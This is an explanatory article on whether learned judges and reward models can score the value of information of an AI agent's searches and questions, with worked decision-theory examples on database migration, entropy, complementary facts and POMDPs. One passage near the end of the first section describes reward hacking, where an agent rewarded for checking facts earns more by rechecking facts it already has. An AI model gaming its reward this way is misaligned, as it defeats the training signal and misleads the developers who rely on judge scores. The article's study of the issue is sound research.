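# Can learned judges estimate the value of information of an agent's actions?

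## What is a learned judge, and what does it judge when an agent gathers information?

In decision theory, the value of information (VoI) is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker makes some observation first, before subtracting the observation's cost. An oil company needs to estimate it when considering whether to drill a test well before buying a lease, and so does a doctor considering a scan before an operation. AI agents now face the same kind of choice many times in a single task, because they can search the web, open files, run tests and ask their users questions before they deliver anything. Their developers increasingly use a second AI model, called a learned judge, to score those steps. The judge returns a number or a preference, usually without calculating VoI, and the score alone does not show whether it would agree with such a calculation.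 This matters because the same scores can guide an agent's next step and train the next version of the agent.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) uses ReAct, a pattern that many search agents follow. On each pass through the loop, the model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search query. The environment returns an observation, which in *SmartSearch* consists of the document fragments that best match the query. The model then uses the whole history so far to write its next thought. The loop ends when the model's action is to give a final answer.

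Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, contrast this with retrieval-augmented generation, an earlier design in which a system typically fetched documents once and then wrote an answer from them. An agent chooses when to search, what to search for and when it has enough, and a run can take many tool calls. Wen and colleagues limit their finished agent to ten per question, while Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ABSeeker*, allow two hundred for the kind of investigation done by products such as OpenAI's Deep Research.

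Suppose a user asks an agent for Kevin McCarthy's date of birth, to print under a photograph that the agent cannot see. The agent searches for the name and finds two people: an American actor born on 15 February 1914 and an American politician born on 26 January 1965. No further search will settle which of them is in the photograph, so the agent asks the user, who replies that it is the actor. The agent then gives its final answer, 15 February 1914. The search and the question are both information-seeking actions, which are steps an agent takes to learn something. Each one changes the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world (here, which McCarthy the user has in mind).

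The full record of such a run is its trajectory, or transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Forms of judge

A learned judge is a trained model that scores an agent's steps or results. The simplest form is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate something. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this form as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the context the developer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. The verdict may be a grade for one item, a preference between two, or a written critique. Such a judge can use only x, C and its training. If an agent reports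 that it fixed a bug and the transcript leaves out the test run, the judge has to guess whether the fix worked. The survey therefore distinguishes judges that gather evidence before they decide, by rereading files, rerunning code or looking up a source. These judges can check instead of guessing, but like the agents they evaluate, they must choose what to check and when to stop.

Developers can also train a model specifically to produce scores, called a reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard construction. The model computes a number f from the task and the work so far, and training adjusts f to fit labels. The labels may mark single steps as right or wrong, or record which of two candidates, u and v, is better. When the labels compare candidates, the model predicts the probability that u beats v as σ(f(u) − f(v)), where σ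 maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Some newer reward models write a critique before they score. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, whereas a process reward model scores the steps leading to it.

Either sort of judge can work from a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language. Rubrics appeal partly because a person can read why a response scored badly, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the usual calculation, in which the judge marks each criterion true or false and the program divides the total weight of the true criteria by the sum of all the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. A criterion that describes a fault can carry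 a negative weight. For its current models, the Chinese company DeepSeek uses a reward model that generates text to score trajectories on tasks whose results are hard to verify, with training data built around rubrics, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Choosing, evaluating and training

Developers put judges to three uses, and each needs something different from the score.

A judge can choose the next action while the agent is running. The agent proposes several candidates, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Zheng and colleagues describe this "best-of-N" selection for whole answers, and search procedures that prune weak partial solutions. Only the order of the candidates matters for this purpose, so adding ten points to every score would not change the choice.

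A judge can also evaluate a finished run, such as when comparing two versions of an agent before release. Anthropic recommends using ordinary code for checks where the task allows it and model-based graders for the rest, and advises teams to compare those graders closely with human experts. Research tasks are hard to judge because what counts as a comprehensive answer depends on what the reader needs it for. Judges are also still unreliable at fine detail. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested frontier models as rubric checkers for deep research and coding agents and found substantial noise in their verdicts, though the stronger models showed promise.

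The remaining use is to supply the reward in training, and here the score shapes the agent itself.

### From outcome rewards to scores for single steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that, at each moment, observes a state, picks an action according to its policy (the rule that gives each action its probability) and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of rewards over time. For a search agent, the state is the trajectory so far and the policy is the language model. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and compares them. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average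 ones less probable.

An outcome reward is a reward for the final result alone. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two search agents from 2025, were trained with outcome rewards. According to *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a simple program compared their final answers with the correct ones and gave no feedback on individual retrieval steps. A process reward is a reward for individual steps. Developers turned to process rewards because of two weaknesses in outcome rewards.

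One weakness of the outcome reward is poor credit assignment, because it treats every step as good if the run succeeded and bad if it failed. Lu and colleagues point out that a failed run may contain a search that found the decisive evidence, and a successful run may contain a mistake the agent later recovered from. With two hundred steps in a run, the outcome reward gives very little guidance about which steps helped.

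The other weakness follows from the GRPO formula. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when they train Qwen3 models of three sizes with eight attempts per question. Between 41% and 48% of the groups had identical outcome rewards. In most of those groups every attempt was correct, so the reward could not separate an attempt that found the answer with two precise queries from one that stumbled on it after many unhelpful ones, a difference that matters for training agents to stop in time.

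Outcome rewards can be used to estimate what a search is worth to an agent. If many runs have reached the same point, and half of them make the search while half skip it, the difference between the two groups' average outcome rewards estimates how much the search improves that agent's answers. This estimate is noisy and takes a lot of compute, but it measures the right quantity as long as the outcome reward measures what the user cares about. A judge can score the step immediately and with little compute, but its score isn't guaranteed to reflect the search's value.

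A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on open-ended medical and scientific questions, using a judge that gave either true-or-false verdicts or marks from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They measured the judge's accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. With the larger of their two judges, the 0-to-10 marks were less accurate in all four settings, but the models trained on them scored higher on average in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because finer marks produce fewer ties, so more groups of answers provide a training signal. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and the models answered without searching, so the result is more a reason for caution about testing judges by accuracy alone than evidence about agents that gather information.

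### What the judge has to answer

The wording of the judge's instruction determines what a step score means. In the instruction published by Wen and colleagues, the judge receives the user's question, the correct answer and the trajectory up to and including the current search. It returns 1 if the purpose of the query was necessary and the results fully answered the query, and 0 otherwise. A separate rule marks a query as redundant if too many of its documents had already appeared in earlier rounds. In one of their examples, an agent has to name the star of the film *An Annapolis Story* who was born on 15 February 1914. Its search for the cast scores 1. Its next query, "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", scores 0 because it returns results about the politician of that name. Adding the word "actor" to the query fixes this.

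Other developers word the task differently. Lu and colleagues start each step at 1 point, add 0.8 for each correct clue it discovers or verifies, and subtract 0.8 for wrongly dismissing one, with further adjustments for ruling out wrong candidates and for the final answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) summarises a related system that scores steps on principles such as correctness, relevance and consistency. *OASES* (2026) rewards a search according to how much it improved the answer a model could give at that point, which is closer to measuring decision quality.

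Timing matters as well as wording, because the value of information is an expectation formed before the observation. Wen and colleagues' judge scores a query after the result is in, and it also has the correct answer. Its score is therefore close to a realised gain, the improvement that one observation brought, which can be zero even for a sensible query. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) is closer to the agent's own position, because it is given what the agent could see at that step and what the agent then did, but none of the later steps.

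In the photograph example, two useful steps can differ greatly in value. Suppose that after the first search the agent considers the actor and the politician equally likely. Guessing would produce a correct caption half the time and asking the user would always produce one, so the question is worth half as much as a correct caption. Now suppose that the agent, having learned that it is the actor, looks up a second biography to confirm the year. If the first source is wrong once in 200 cases and the second would always expose the error, this search is worth one two-hundredth as much as a correct caption, or a hundredth as much as the question. Both steps are relevant and return accurate information, and a judge that looks for thoroughness could give them the same mark. The value of a step also depends on the stakes. If the date is going on a gravestone, the second search may well be worth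 making, even though the query and its results are the same. Expected information gain, a related measure that counts the expected fall in uncertainty in bits, would not change either.

A judge that never computes such quantities still ranks actions implicitly, through the scores it gives or the choices it makes. If this implicit ranking agrees well with the ranking by net value of information (VoI minus the cost of making the observation), the judge is a good guide to which search to run next. But a ranking of searches alone does not show when to stop. For example, when a reward model learns from pairs of candidates, its training depends only on the difference between their scores, f(u) − f(v). Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no special meaning and cannot mark the point where another search stops being worth its cost. The judge can avoid this problem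 if "answer now" is one of the options it scores.

Calibrated inquiry means gathering information when its net value is positive and stopping when it is not. Anthropic faced this problem when it built web search for its Claude.ai assistant. The company warns that a test set that only checks whether the agent searches when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its team therefore included both questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, and questions that need a search, such as the weather. Finding a balance took many rounds of adjustment. Some judges' criteria also encourage agents to stop when they have enough information. One of the rubrics that Liu and colleagues' system wrote for itself and reused most often concerns stopping once the evidence is sufficient. Its title also includes cross-validation, but the judge has to decide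 how much is enough.

The central question is whether a judge's implicit ranking of steps matches their ranking by net value of information, and whether its scores also show when no remaining step is worth taking. Training an agent on the judge's scores makes both harder because of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking with rubrics as overfitting to a brittle set of criteria. For example, an agent that earns points for checking its facts can earn more by checking facts it already has. A judge might therefore rank an untrained agent's ordinary steps roughly by net value, but misjudge the steps an agent learns to produce once its reward depends on that judge.

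## How is the value of information defined, and where do the formal measures disagree?

Comparing a judge's ranking of steps with a ranking by net value requires calculating each step's net value. That calculation uses the agent's belief, the actions available to it, and a number for how good each action would be in each possible state of the world. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) trace the value of information to Ronald Howard's 1966 work in decision analysis and Dennis Lindley's 1956 work in statistics. Howard studied what an observation is worth to someone making a decision, and Lindley studied how much an experiment reveals. Measures built on these two ideas can rank the same steps in opposite orders.

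### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to move a company's database to a new system by loading the latest backup. If the backup is valid, migrating is worth +10. If it is corrupt, the company loses data and migrating is worth −100. Postponing is worth 0. The agent believes the backup has a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, so migrating now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. Without more information, the agent postpones.

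A perfect check would read every record and show for certain whether the backup is valid. The agent would find a valid backup nine times in ten, migrate and gain 10. Otherwise it would postpone and get 0. The average payoff would be 9, compared with 0 without the check, so the check has a VoI of 9. If the computing time and delay reduce the payoff by 4, the check's net value is 5.

A quick test that reads only a sample of the records would catch 80% of corrupt backups and pass all valid ones. Out of 100 such backups, 90 are valid and pass, 8 are corrupt and fail, and 2 are corrupt but pass. After a pass, the probability of corruption is 2/92, or about 2.2%, which is low enough that migrating is the better action. Over the 100 cases, the agent gains 90 × 10 and loses 2 × 100, for an average gain of 7 per case. Subtracting the test's cost of 1 leaves a net value of 6, which is higher than that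 of the perfect check.

After the quick test passes, the agent could still run the perfect check. The check would remove a 2.2% chance of losing 100, so it would be worth about 2.2, less than its cost of 4. A calibrated agent therefore migrates without it. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) gives the general reason for stopping like this: test results are often highly correlated, so extra tests add less and less, and at some point the gain is less than the cost.

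### The definitions

Write s for the state of the world, p(s) for its probability under the agent's belief, a for an action, and u(a, s) for the utility of that action in that state. The best the agent can do on its current belief is

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

In words, the agent averages each action's utility over the states and takes the action with the highest average. If it could learn the state first, it would choose the best action separately in each state and only then average. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between the two:

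EVPI = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − V₀.

Most observations reveal the state only partly. For an observation with possible results y, the agent updates its belief to p(s | y) by Bayes' rule and picks the best action for the new belief. The expected value of sample information (EVSI), which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised in the 1960s, averages over the results the agent might see:

EVSI = Σ_y p(y) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | y) u(a, s) − V₀.

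The VoI of a step is its EVSI, and EVPI is the special case where the result reveals the state completely. No observation of the state can be worth more than EVPI, so the database agent can reject any check that costs more than 9 without knowing how accurate it is.

Net value, VoI − c for an observation with cost c, treats cost as a penalty that lowers the reward. Krause and Guestrin distinguish this from a budget, which limits total spending without changing the reward. An agent facing a penalty should stop when no further step, or series of steps, is worth its cost. If the agent has only a budget, leaving a tool call unused saves nothing, so it has no reason to stop while any remaining call has value. The caps on tool calls in the previous section are budgets of this kind.

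The realised gain from a single observation can be far from its VoI. Compared with postponing, the quick test gains 10 in 90% of cases, gains nothing in 8%, and loses 100 in the 2% where it misses a corrupt backup. A judge that looked only at one of those losses would score the test poorly, even though its expected gain was 7 when the agent chose it.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

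The VoI of an observation is never negative for an ideal Bayesian agent, meaning one that updates its belief correctly and then takes the best action for it. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on fairness in experimental design, includes a one-line proof. In terms of utility, it comes down to

Σ_y p(y) maxₐ U(a | y) ≥ maxₐ Σ_y p(y) U(a | y) = V₀,

where U(a | y) is the expected utility of action a after result y. On the left, the agent can choose a different action for each result. On the right, it has to choose one action for all of them. Since it can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, the extra freedom can't lower its average.

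The guarantee fails for an agent that responds badly to the result. Suppose a test catches only 5% of corrupt backups and passes all valid ones. After a pass, the probability of corruption is 9.5%. Migrating is better than postponing only when that probability is below 1/11, about 9.1%, so an ideal agent postpones whatever the result, and the test is worth 0. An operator who migrates whenever the test passes would average −0.5, which is worse than having no test.

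This matters for agents that report to people, because the person who acts on a finding may not act as the agent would. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) replaces the ideal decision with a model of how the recipient will act. It scores each experiment by its "usage risk", the loss the experimenter should expect when the recipient's rule determines the action. It also allows for uncertainty about who the recipient will be. For the operator above, the very weak test has a negative value even if it is free.

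### Measuring information in bits

Lindley's measure leaves the decision out. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he was looking for a way to compare experiments when the purpose is simply to gain knowledge about something. Uncertainty about a quantity S is its entropy,

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something already known. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average fall in entropy that an observation brings:

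EIG = H(S) − Σ_y p(y) H(S | y).

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that EIG equals the mutual information between the result and the quantity S, so it can also be calculated as how much knowing S would reduce uncertainty about the result. EIG is now the standard objective in much of experimental design, and *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses it as part of a training reward for language models.

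In the database example, the entropy of the backup's state is 0.469 bits. The perfect check removes all of it. The quick test leaves an average of 0.139 bits, so its EIG is about 0.33 bits.

Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of eight equally likely teams owns one of the tables. Looking this up would give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, over six times as many as the perfect check gives. But who owns the table doesn't affect whether the agent should migrate, so the lookup is worth 0, and its net value is negative if it has any cost.

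| Step | Cost | VoI | Net value | EIG about the backup | EIG about everything unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| Quick test | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.33 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Owner lookup | small | 0 | below 0 | 0 bits | 3 bits |

EIG about everything unknown ranks the owner lookup first, the perfect check second and the quick test third. VoI before costs ranks the perfect check first, the quick test second and the lookup third. Net value ranks the quick test first, the perfect check second and the lookup third. An agent that followed EIG would therefore start with the owner lookup, the only step that can't help it.

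One fix is to measure EIG only about the backup's state. Statisticians similarly set aside "nuisance parameters", which a model needs but nobody wants to learn about. With this change, the owner lookup ranks last and the order matches VoI before costs. The order still doesn't match net value, because the perfect check gives more bits than the quick test but isn't worth the extra 3 it costs.

Subtracting costs from EIG would require a fixed value per bit, and no single value is right even in this small example. The perfect check is worth 19.2 per bit and the quick test 21.2. The value per bit also changes with the stakes. If the gains and losses from migrating both double, each test still provides the same number of bits, but the net value of the perfect check rises to 14 and that of the quick test to 13, so the perfect check becomes the better choice.

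A check can give more bits and yet be worth less. If the agent thought the backup equally likely to be valid or corrupt, the perfect check would give 1 bit instead of 0.469, but its value would fall to 5, because half the time it would confirm that the agent should postpone. Entropy is highest when the probability of corruption is 1/2, while the perfect check is worth most when that probability is 1/11, the point at which the agent is indifferent between migrating and postponing.

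Information gain can favor the wrong observation even when the target is narrowed further, to the best decision itself. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves this with an agent that has to state two unknown bits. One is a fair coin with a small penalty for a mistake, and the other equals 1 with a small probability q and has a large penalty. The best decision is to state both bits correctly, so learning either one gives information about the best decision. Revealing the fair coin gives more information, but if its penalty is ε times the other bit's, revealing it has only ε/(2q) of the value of revealing the other bit. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, that is a tenth. The ratio approaches zero as ε shrinks, so the observation chosen by information gain can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the value of the better one.

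The measures also disagree in realistic design problems. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) compared designs chosen for information gain with designs chosen for a later decision, in locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses. The designs chosen for the decision served its goals better. The range of nearly optimal designs was also much wider when judged by the decision than by information gain, because many differences in what an experiment revealed about the model made little difference to the decision. This suggests that some of a judge's departures from an EIG ranking may have little effect on the decision.

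### What can be ranked for everyone

Every decision-maker would rank some pairs of experiments the same way. David Blackwell proved in 1951 that experiment A is worth at least as much as experiment B in every decision problem if and only if B is a garbled version of A. This means that someone could produce B's result using only A's result and random noise.

The perfect check and the quick test are such a pair. Randomly changing one in five of the perfect check's "corrupt" results to "pass" reproduces the quick test. Everyone should therefore value the perfect check at least as highly as the quick test before costs, whatever they plan to do with the backup.

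Most pairs of experiments are not related in this way. For example, a strict test might fail every corrupt backup but also 30% of the valid ones. It passes 63% of backups, and the agent can migrate safely after a pass, so the test is worth 6.3, slightly less than the quick test's 7. If loading a corrupt backup costs 1,000 instead of 100, the strict test is still worth 6.3, but the quick test becomes worthless, because a backup that passes it still has a 2.2% chance of being corrupt, which is too high for the agent to migrate. EIG about the backup is 0.33 bits for the quick test and about 0.16 for the strict test at either cost, so at the higher cost the worthless test has the higher EIG.

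A judge that doesn't know the decision can therefore be sure how two steps rank only if one step's result is a garbled version of the other's, and only if costs are ignored. Any score that ranks all possible steps in a single order will be wrong for some decision-makers.

### Which measures match some decision

Even if no measure of information is right for every decision, a measure may still be right for at least one. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show when this is true for measures that score a single piece of news by how it changed someone's belief. They define the value of news that moves a belief from q to p as the expected utility of the best action for p minus that of the best action for q, with both expectations calculated using p. This is the gain from changing actions after the news, judged by the new belief. They call a measure valid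 if it equals this value in at least one decision problem.

The simplest example has two actions, and which one is better depends on whether a probability is above or below 0.5. News that moves the probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 because it changes the action. News that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing because it leaves the action the same, even though the two changes in belief are almost the same size.

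A measure is valid exactly when it has three properties: news that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero, the score is never negative, and the expected total score from two observations does not depend on their order. The last property rules out every measure that is a distance in the mathematical sense, including the plain distance between the old and new beliefs.

Scoring an observation by the distance it moves a probability can give an agent more credit for learning the same thing in more steps. Suppose a probability starts at 0.5 and one observation settles the question, moving it to 0 or 1. The distance is 0.5. If the agent first makes a weak observation that moves the probability to 0.4 or 0.6, and then settles the question, the first step scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.48 on average, for a total of 0.58. With squared distance, both routes score 0.25 on average. Frankel and Kamenica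 show that, in a class of situations where someone is paid for revealing information over time, the valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward delay. A developer who wants to reward an agent for changes in its belief therefore has a good reason to avoid plain distance.

EIG is the VoI for a particular decision problem, in which the agent reports a probability for each possible state and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives EIG this way. The disagreements in the database example arise because migrating a database is a different decision problem. EIG may work well for an agent whose user only wants accurate probabilities.

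Frankel and Kamenica also show that a measure of uncertainty must be paired with the right measure of information. Entropy belongs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The expected divergence always equals the expected fall in entropy, but the two can differ widely for a single result. Suppose the database agent has passed the quick test and is about to migrate, with a 2.2% chance of corruption, when it finds an error in the backup's log that raises the chance to 30%. Entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.88 bits, and the divergence is about +0.80 bits. The log entry is worth 23 to the decision, because migrating would now lose 23 on average and the agent can postpone instead. A judge that scored steps by the fall in entropy would give −0.73 to this step, the most useful discovery of the run.

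### Facts that are worthless alone

The calculations so far valued one step at a time. An agent uses one-step lookahead, also called a greedy or myopic rule, if it values steps this way, takes the one with the highest net value, and stops when no step has a positive net value. The rule fails when facts are valuable only in combination.

Suppose the database agent can't run its earlier tests but can compare checksums. A checksum is a code computed from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the contents do. The agent can read the checksum recorded when the backup was made and compute a fresh one from the current backup. Seeing only one of them tells the agent practically nothing about whether the backup is valid, but comparing them settles the question and is worth 9. If each costs 2 to obtain, the pair has a net value of 5, but one-step lookahead gives each a net value of −2,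 so the agent stops and postpones. EIG about the backup is also zero for each checksum alone. EIG about everything unknown would be high for both, since a checksum is a long string that the agent can't predict, but it would be just as high for any other random string on the disk.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such facts complements, because each becomes more valuable once the other is known. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature or dew point alone is only weak evidence about rain, but rain is likely when the two are close. Facts are substitutes if each becomes less valuable once the other is known, like a barometer reading and a look at a cloudy sky. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes an extreme case of complements, in which the answer depends on whether two random bits differ. Under squared-error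 loss, each bit is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1/4.

Observations can also be complements because of the decision's payoffs, even when the observations themselves are unremarkable. Krause and Guestrin give an example in which an agent labels an item as one of two equally likely types. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer earns 0. Two independent tests are each right three times in four. After one test, labelling the item earns 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0 on average, no better than declining, so one test alone is worth nothing. With two tests, the agent is confident enough to answer when they agree, and it declines when they disagree. Both are right in 9 cases out of 16 and both are wrong in 1, so the pair is worth 9/16 × 1 − 1/16 × 3 = 6/16.

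The first of these two tests gives 0.19 bits about the item's type and the second adds 0.14, so the information has diminishing returns even though the tests have value only once both are run. An agent guided by EIG would run the first test, while one guided by one-step VoI would have no reason to. EIG measures the pair's total value less accurately than VoI, but it can still be the better guide for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

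The full solution is to value whole plans. *Action-BED* (2026) chooses a policy for the entire series of experiments based on the expected loss of the final action, assuming the agent will act as well as possible on what it learns. The value of reading the recorded checksum then depends on whether the agent goes on to compute the fresh one. Valuing whole plans is difficult because there are so many of them. With 20 possible observations there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and more plans if each step can depend on earlier results. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best set of observations is intractable in general, and that calculating VoI exactly is as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, even in some very simple probability models. Estimating VoI from random samples is much easier.

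### When one step at a time is good enough

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a guarantee for greedy selection under two conditions. Let Δ(s | ψ) be the expected improvement from step s when the agent has already made the observations ψ. The problem is adaptive monotone if Δ(s | ψ) is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if adding observations to ψ never increases Δ(s | ψ), whatever those observations turn out to be. When both hold, an agent that always takes the step with the largest expected improvement achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best possible plan achieves with the same number of steps. If steps have different costs, the greedy rule divides each expected improvement by the step's cost.

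The guarantee also tolerates errors by a learned judge. If the chosen step always offers at least 1/α of the best available improvement, the agent still achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/α) of the optimum. For example, if the judge's favourite step is always at least half as good as the best one (α = 2), the agent is guaranteed about 39% of the optimum. So a judge can be fairly inaccurate about single steps and still support reasonable searches, if the condition holds.

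VoI itself often fails the condition, as the checksums and the labelling example show. Greedy selection then has no such guarantee. For problems with complements, Chen and Waggoner prove that any algorithm that can only query the value of one set of observations at a time may need exponentially many queries to guarantee even a small fraction of the optimum. They also show that, apart from trivial cases, no set of facts consists of substitutes in every decision problem. Whether an agent can safely look only one step ahead therefore depends on the decision as well as the facts.

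Sometimes the agent can use a different objective that satisfies the condition. For diagnosing which of many possible faults is real, Golovin and Krause show that the total probability of the faults a test rules out has diminishing returns, so greedy testing works well. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a similar guarantee for choosing a set of observations by information gain, under weak assumptions. These results are one argument for rewarding agents with EIG even when the goal is a good decision, as long as the EIG is about the quantity the decision depends on.

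The diagnosis guarantee is strongest when each possible fault determines the result of every test. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends it to tests that sometimes give the wrong result, but only if each test has two possible results and its errors are independent of the other tests' errors. A web search has many possible results, and two pages that repeat the same mistake have often copied it from the same source. The theory therefore doesn't establish how much a web-searching agent loses by judging its steps one at a time.

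## What must a judge know to score an information-seeking action correctly?

In reinforcement learning, an action's value, written Q, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q therefore measures the value of a whole plan rather than a single step. A judge whose scores equalled Q would score information-seeking actions correctly without calculating VoI.

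### From action values to the value of information

Let b be the agent's belief, and suppose the agent can either act now or make one observation first. Acting now is worth V₀, the best it can do on its current belief. If it observes first, it pays the cost c, sees a result and takes the best action for its new belief. By the definition of VoI, that is worth V₀ + VoI − c on average. The difference between the two scores is therefore

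Q(b, observe) − Q(b, act now) = VoI − c,

which is the net value of the observation. In the database example, where migrating gains 10 with a valid backup and loses 100 with a corrupt one, Q is 0 for postponing, 5 for the perfect check and 6 for the quick test. Once the quick test has passed, migrating straight away is worth about 7.6 and running the perfect check first is worth about 5.8, so the scores also tell the agent to stop.

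Q also handles combinations of facts, because it includes the value of the best continuation. One-step lookahead valued reading the recorded checksum at −2, but the action's Q is 5 because the agent goes on to compute the fresh checksum.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for problems in which an agent can't see the state and must choose actions according to its belief about it. The model has no separate category for information-seeking actions, because in general every action both affects the world and reveals something about it. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also delays its arrival, and a robot that runs into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

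Their best-known example has an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45. After the agent has heard the tiger once, opening the other door still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it about 97% sure. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required margin rises to five. The right amount of listening follows from the payoffs and the accuracy, without a separate reward for information.

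### What the score depends on

To score an information-seeking action correctly, a judge must account for four things, whether or not it represents them explicitly: the agent's belief, the likely results of the observation, how each result would affect the decision, and the resources the action uses.

The judge has to use a belief that matches what the agent has seen, which may be less than the judge knows. Suppose the judge is a stronger model that recognises the backup software as very reliable and puts the chance of corruption at 0.5% instead of 10%. By that estimate, the perfect check is worth 0.5 and costs 4, so the judge marks it as wasteful. That would be fair if the agent also knew the software, but the check may be sensible for an agent that doesn't.

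A judge can just as easily be wrong about the likely results. A judge that treats the quick test as perfect scores it at 8 instead of 6, and one that assumes a search will find a fact nobody has put online will overrate the search. To assess how a result would change the decision, the judge needs information about the decision and its stakes, which the transcript may not include. The transcript may also not show an action's downsides. A question to the user takes up one line whether it interrupts a chat or wakes an engineer in the middle of the night.

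Scoring is harder when the agent's belief is wrong. Suppose 10% of backups like this one are corrupt but the agent believes the figure is 1%. It will migrate by default, for an average payoff of −1. With the perfect check it would average 9, so the check improves its results by 10, compared with 9 for a well-calibrated agent. Yet the agent would value the check at only 1 and skip it. To score the check correctly, the judge has to combine the true frequency of corruption, among cases that look like this one to the agent, with what this particular agent would do with and without the result. If the agent is calibrated and acts well, the judge can work out both from the agent's belief.

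### Judges that know the true state

Now suppose the judge knows whether the backup is corrupt and compares each action with the best one for that state. If the backup is valid, migrating is worth 10 and checking first is worth 6. If it is corrupt, postponing is worth 0 and checking first is worth −4. In both states, checking first is worth 4 less than the best action because the check itself subtracts 4. This judge would score every check as a waste because it already knows what the check would reveal.

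Averaging the scores over the agent's belief removes this error but can introduce another. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, proposed an approximation of this kind, called QMDP. It first solves the easier problem in which the agent can see the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and then scores each action by its average:

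Q_MDP(b, a) = Σₛ p(s) Q(s, a).

Spaan, in a 2012 textbook chapter on POMDPs, explains the flaw. The formula assumes that all uncertainty about the state will disappear after one action, whatever the action is. Applied to the database example, with an idle step that costs 0.1 and reveals nothing, it gives these scores:

| Step | Q if valid | Q if corrupt | QMDP score | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
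| Migrate now | 10 | −100 | −1 | −1 |
| Postpone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect check | 6 | −4 | 5 | 5 |
| Quick test | 9 | −1 | 8 | 6 |
| Idle step | 9.9 | −0.1 | 8.9 | −0.1 |

QMDP scores the perfect check correctly because that check really does remove all the uncertainty. It overrates the quick test and rates the idle step highest. Idling leaves the belief unchanged, so an agent that followed these scores would keep idling and never decide. QMDP ranks the steps that put off the decision only by cost, so a check scores no higher than a pause with the same cost.

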